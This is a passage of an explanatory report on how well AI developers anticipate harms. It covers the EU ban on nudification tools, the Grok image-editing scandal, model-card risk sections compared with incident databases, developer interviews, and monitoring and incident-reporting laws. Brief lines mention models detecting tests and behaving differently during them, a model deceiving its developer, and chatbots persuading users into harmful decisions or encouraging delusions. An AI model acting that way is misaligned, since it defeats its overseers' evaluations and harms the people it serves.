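Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell, supply or use such systems in the EU, and can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ban also covers general systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing this material. A developer that sells an image editor for other purposes therefore still needs those safeguards.

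The ban differs from the duty to assess risks before launch because the developer's forecast doesn't matter. X could argue under the Digital Services Act that it had not expected Grok to have a critical impact. Regulators enforcing the ban can simply examine what the system produces and what safeguards it has.

The ban may still miss many of the images that caused the outcry. It covers realistic material showing a person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). On a plain reading, a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini shows neither, yet the CCDH counted such pictures as sexualised. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, could clarify whether the ban covers them.

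Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Meta, Google Search and the app stores of Apple and Google. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make such images, which found that a new US law had not reduced the activity. Regulators can reach a large company with offices and revenue in Europe more easily than an anonymous forum, so the ban may do more to change products like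 Grok than to close older sites.

### A harm that was already happening

xAI had warning of the harm before it launched Grok's image editing. Outsiders had described the harm in writing four months before the launch, and it had been visible on X for at least six months. A premortem or a panel of advisers would have added little to what users' posts already showed.

The second of the four questions, whether the people who made the decision gave weight to the harm, is harder to answer. The limit on uploaded photos in August suggests that someone at xAI took the danger seriously then. The public doesn't know who decided to let Grok edit real photos on X in December, or whether that person considered the earlier limit. xAI might have expected some abuse but misjudged its scale, since Grok produced far fewer images before Musk's posts than after them. Virginia's attorney general gives a harsher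 explanation, that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". That is an allegation, but Musk's bikini picture and the slow response make it hard to believe that preventing this misuse was a priority.

No warning seems to have changed the design before the launch. The changes in January followed a public scandal, investigations in several countries and temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia. The changes sharply reduced the number of images, but people who paid or used the Grok app could still do much of what they could before.

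## Risks in model cards compared with recorded AI incidents

Most of the products discussed so far attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often developers foresee harms in general. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample. It collected risks from model cards, the short documents developers publish with AI models to explain their uses, limits and risks. It compared these risks with those researchers worry about and with harms reported in the news.

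### Mostly empty risk sections

The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. In July 2024 the site held 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance. Usually the developer had left the template's request for risk details unanswered.

The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Many were copies, probably because people who adapt someone else's model often reuse its card. After removing repeats and merging similar entries, Rao and colleagues were left with 2,863 distinct risks.

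Some warnings in model cards were precise enough to act on, such as one about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Others, such as "makes mistakes", were nearly useless. One developer of a text-to-video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to fraud, fake pornography or no harm.

A developer who leaves the risk section of a model card empty may still have foreseen some risks. A hobbyist who uploads a slightly altered model may not expect anyone to use it, and a company may keep its risk analysis private. But the next developer who builds a product with the model gets no warning from the card.

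### Developers, researchers and the news

Rao and colleagues represented the researchers' view with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 43 published frameworks. For actual harms, they used 869 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database up to January 2025.

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, together with system failures | 27% |
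| System failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on technical problems and that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The largest gap is for malicious use, which makes up 4% of developers' mentions of risk but 22% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents.

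### Shares of a list are not predictions

The percentages compare how much attention each type of risk receives, not whether anyone predicted it. A developer who lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of misuse has still foreseen misuse, even though it makes up only a tenth of the list. Developers mentioned malicious use about 1,500 times, while the database recorded about 190 incidents of it. These counts don't show that developers forecast well, because Rao and colleagues did not match the cards with incidents involving the same models, and many of the incidents are older than the cards.

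The two lists also cover different mixes of AI systems. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted by hand 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Malicious use was the most common cause of incidents for every kind of output except text, where false statements by the model were a frequent cause. Images, video, audio or a mixture of outputs were involved in 56% of these incidents, but only 17% of the risks in Rao and colleagues' catalogue concern models that produce anything besides text. Developers of text models could therefore describe their own products accurately and still appear to neglect misuse when their model cards are compared with the incidents.

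A model card's purpose also affects which risks it lists. Model cards help other developers choose a model, and a warning that a model handles some languages badly is more useful to them than a general warning that criminals could misuse it. Companies that offer a finished product to the public have more reason to discuss misuse, and five of the twelve risks in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 concern it.

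Sorting by GPT-4o introduces some error. The model assigned each risk listed by developers and each incident to a single category, although a fake video of a politician could count as either misinformation or malicious use. Rao and colleagues tested it on the researchers' risks, which people had already sorted, and it matched the human sorting 83% of the time. It wrongly put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use. Similar mistakes with the incidents would add about three percentage points to that category, unless mistakes in the other direction cancelled them out. That would explain more than half of the gap between researchers (17%) and incidents (22%), but it could not explain the 18-point gap between developers and incidents.

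Rao and colleagues also interpret the gaps inconsistently. They call it a blind spot when experts mention a risk less often than it appears among incidents, but forward-looking when researchers mention a risk more often, as with socioeconomic harm, because such harms take longer to appear. Both explanations may be right, but this approach could never show that researchers worry too much about a risk.

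After these corrections, there is still good evidence that the people who write model cards rarely discuss misuse. Misuse seems to be common, since Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents. But these figures don't show whether the writers could have foreseen it, and older cards would allow a fairer test. Rao and colleagues also analysed cards from before October 2022, in which malicious use made up only about 1% of the distinct risks. Someone could compare those cards with later incidents involving the same models. The share rose to 4% by 2024, which may mean that developers add a danger to their cards once it is in the news, although Rao and colleagues think the growing number of models that handle images is a likely cause.

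### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, which volunteer editors review, but most entries depend on news coverage of the event. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, caution that reported incidents may be the ones that attract the most attention rather than the most probable or severe.

Li and colleagues expect sensational and easily understood harms, such as fake videos of celebrities, to be overrepresented among recorded incidents. Companies have little reason to publicise the faults they find in their own products, and some employees hide their use of AI at work. This bias probably inflates the share of incidents that involve malicious use. A fraud that uses a fake video of a chief executive is newsworthy, whereas a hiring tool that ranks some applicants too low may never be noticed.

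Li and colleagues put only 6 of the 499 incidents in their category for cases where the developer failed to anticipate a plausible use. News reports seldom reveal what a company expected before launch, so the coders would rarely have had evidence of such a failure, and the low count doesn't show that developers foresaw the other 493. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

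Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible because generative AI lets users make convincing material about other people. However, Velázquez and colleagues used language models to sort their incidents, while Li and colleagues sorted theirs by hand, which may explain part of the difference.

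### Overreliance and companion chatbots

Overreliance accounts for 7% of the researchers' risks and 2% of incidents, or about 17 cases. Incident databases record single events, and a person who gradually gives up friends for a chatbot may never experience an event that a journalist would report. Li and colleagues list psychological addiction, isolation and declining critical thinking among the harms that databases are likely to miss for this reason. The lower share of incidents is therefore weak evidence that researchers worry too much about overreliance.

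Later evidence suggests the researchers were right to pay attention. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which covers research published before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that tens of millions of people use companion apps, and that a small share of them show signs of growing lonelier and socialising less. If that share were 1% of 20 million users, it would be 200,000 people. As with heavy use of ChatGPT, the loneliness may have preceded the use of the apps. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

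The mental health crises among ChatGPT users show that incident counts can be a poor measure of this kind of harm. A database could include every crisis that reporters found and still omit nearly all of the far larger number of people who seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, some of whom may be perfectly well.

This evidence doesn't show what share of newer incidents involve overreliance. Researchers could find out fairly easily, because MIT's AI Incident Tracker now sorts incidents into the same seven categories that Rao and colleagues used. The share may well have risen since January 2025, but part of any rise would be due to lawsuits and press coverage, which can make a person's long, private decline reportable as an incident.

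### Why developers miss harms

Interviews help explain why warnings are scarce. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on the subject, and four said they spent none.

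The researchers had no established method for anticipating harms, and universities rewarded them for publishing quickly. Several assumed that work meant to benefit society was unlikely to hurt anyone. Others relied on their university's ethics board to notice problems, although American rules bar these boards from considering a project's wider effects on society. One researcher put a demo of a language system online, expecting few people to try it. People sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it.

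Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Security and Privacy Software Creators’ Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, interviewed 14 people who worked on security software such as password managers and private browsers. Although they think about attackers for a living and protected users' data carefully, they had no systematic way of looking for other harms and mostly waited for complaints. Complaints about an app that detects stalking software rose after its makers added a warning that may have alerted some of the abusers.

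Waiting for complaints works badly when a product harms people who don't use it, as in most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied. A customer who can't log in will contact support or leave a bad review, but someone who loses money to a scammer's cloned voice may never learn which company's software produced it.

Some of these developers had described a harm, but the description had little chance of changing the design. The maker of one password manager planned to let managers see which websites their employees logged in to, and knew that employers might misuse this for surveillance. A privacy engineer at a browser company said that nobody there had the authority "to stop a feature from rolling out because of a perceived ethical risk".

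Both studies are small, and the participants may have exaggerated their concern for ethics to make a good impression. Do and colleagues interviewed academics, who usually have less control over a finished product than companies do. But later work on AI developers, including the "sticky stories" study, is consistent with the interviews. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on the most capable AI systems, found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a product.

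Prompting seems to help people foresee harms. When Ramulu and colleagues asked about specific harms taken from nine published toolkits, participants thought of problems they had not considered. This agrees with the experiments on tools that show developers past incidents. Personal experience had a stronger effect, at least in these interviews. Of the 18 researchers who had seen unintended consequences, 13 described how this affected their later decisions, and three had abandoned a project or an idea.

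### Tests before release and real use

Companies can also test a model for harms before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from such tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Test conditions differ from real use, and people apply general-purpose models to tasks that nobody tested. Models are also increasingly able to detect tests and may behave differently during them. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before a model is released, its developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

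Many tests have also left out how people use AI systems. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that, of evaluations up to December 2023, fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with a system and fewer than 10% considered the wider setting. A test of whether a chatbot's medical answers are correct, for example, will not show whether patients misunderstand them. The figures are three years old, and OpenAI, for one, now simulates long conversations and replays real ones in its tests.

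Companies narrow the search further by choosing what to look for. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as helping with biological weapons, and pay less systematic attention to the settings in which people will use it. For instance, Grok's ability to post edited photos under a stranger's picture was much more unusual than its ability to edit them.

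### How far monitoring fills the gap

Medicine has long accepted that clinical trials will miss some harms. Weidinger and colleagues point out that unexpected side effects are almost impossible to anticipate, especially in groups that took little part in the trials. Health workers, patients and manufacturers therefore report suspected side effects to public databases. One such database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Regulators issued a warning and adjusted the dosage for males aged 12 to 17, who were most affected.

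AI has parts of such a system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how providers scan requests and answers as they occur, then examine suspicious conversations more thoroughly and search stored records for patterns. Automated monitoring still misses a lot. In one study of cloud services that run generative AI, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the faults. Many of those faults were probably technical, and a monitor is even less likely to detect harm that happens outside the service, such as a victim paying a scammer.

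Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring and no widely used system for reporting near misses, which other high-risk industries routinely collect. Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe monitoring after release as mostly voluntary and fragmented. A few developers publish summaries of how people use their models, but outsiders can rarely link this data to reports of harm. Without that link, 50 reports about a chatbot could mean it harms one user in a thousand or one in ten million. Closer monitoring would reduce users' privacy, however, because companies would have to keep and read more private conversations.

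New laws make some reporting compulsory, but their definitions are narrow. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting "serious incidents":

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it causes injury or death. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody has been harmed yet. New York has adopted the same definition.

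The two American laws would therefore have done little about the harms in Rao and colleagues' table. Neither a chatbot that encourages delusions nor an image editor that makes strangers appear nude seems to meet the definition. The laws may help governments notice early signs of a disaster, but they won't provide the steady flow of ordinary reports that drug regulators receive.

The lack of reports also makes it hard to learn which precautions work. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world is limited, partly for this reason. If reports of fraud fall after a company adds a filter, the filter may have worked, criminals may have moved to another model, or victims may have stopped reporting.

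Monitoring is hardest for downloadable models, such as those on Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall these models after release, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that developers can't observe much of their use. Li and colleagues found that every tool they could identify behind a fake nude was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. Developers of downloadable models therefore have to find most of their mistakes before release, while a company that runs its own chatbot can correct some after launch.
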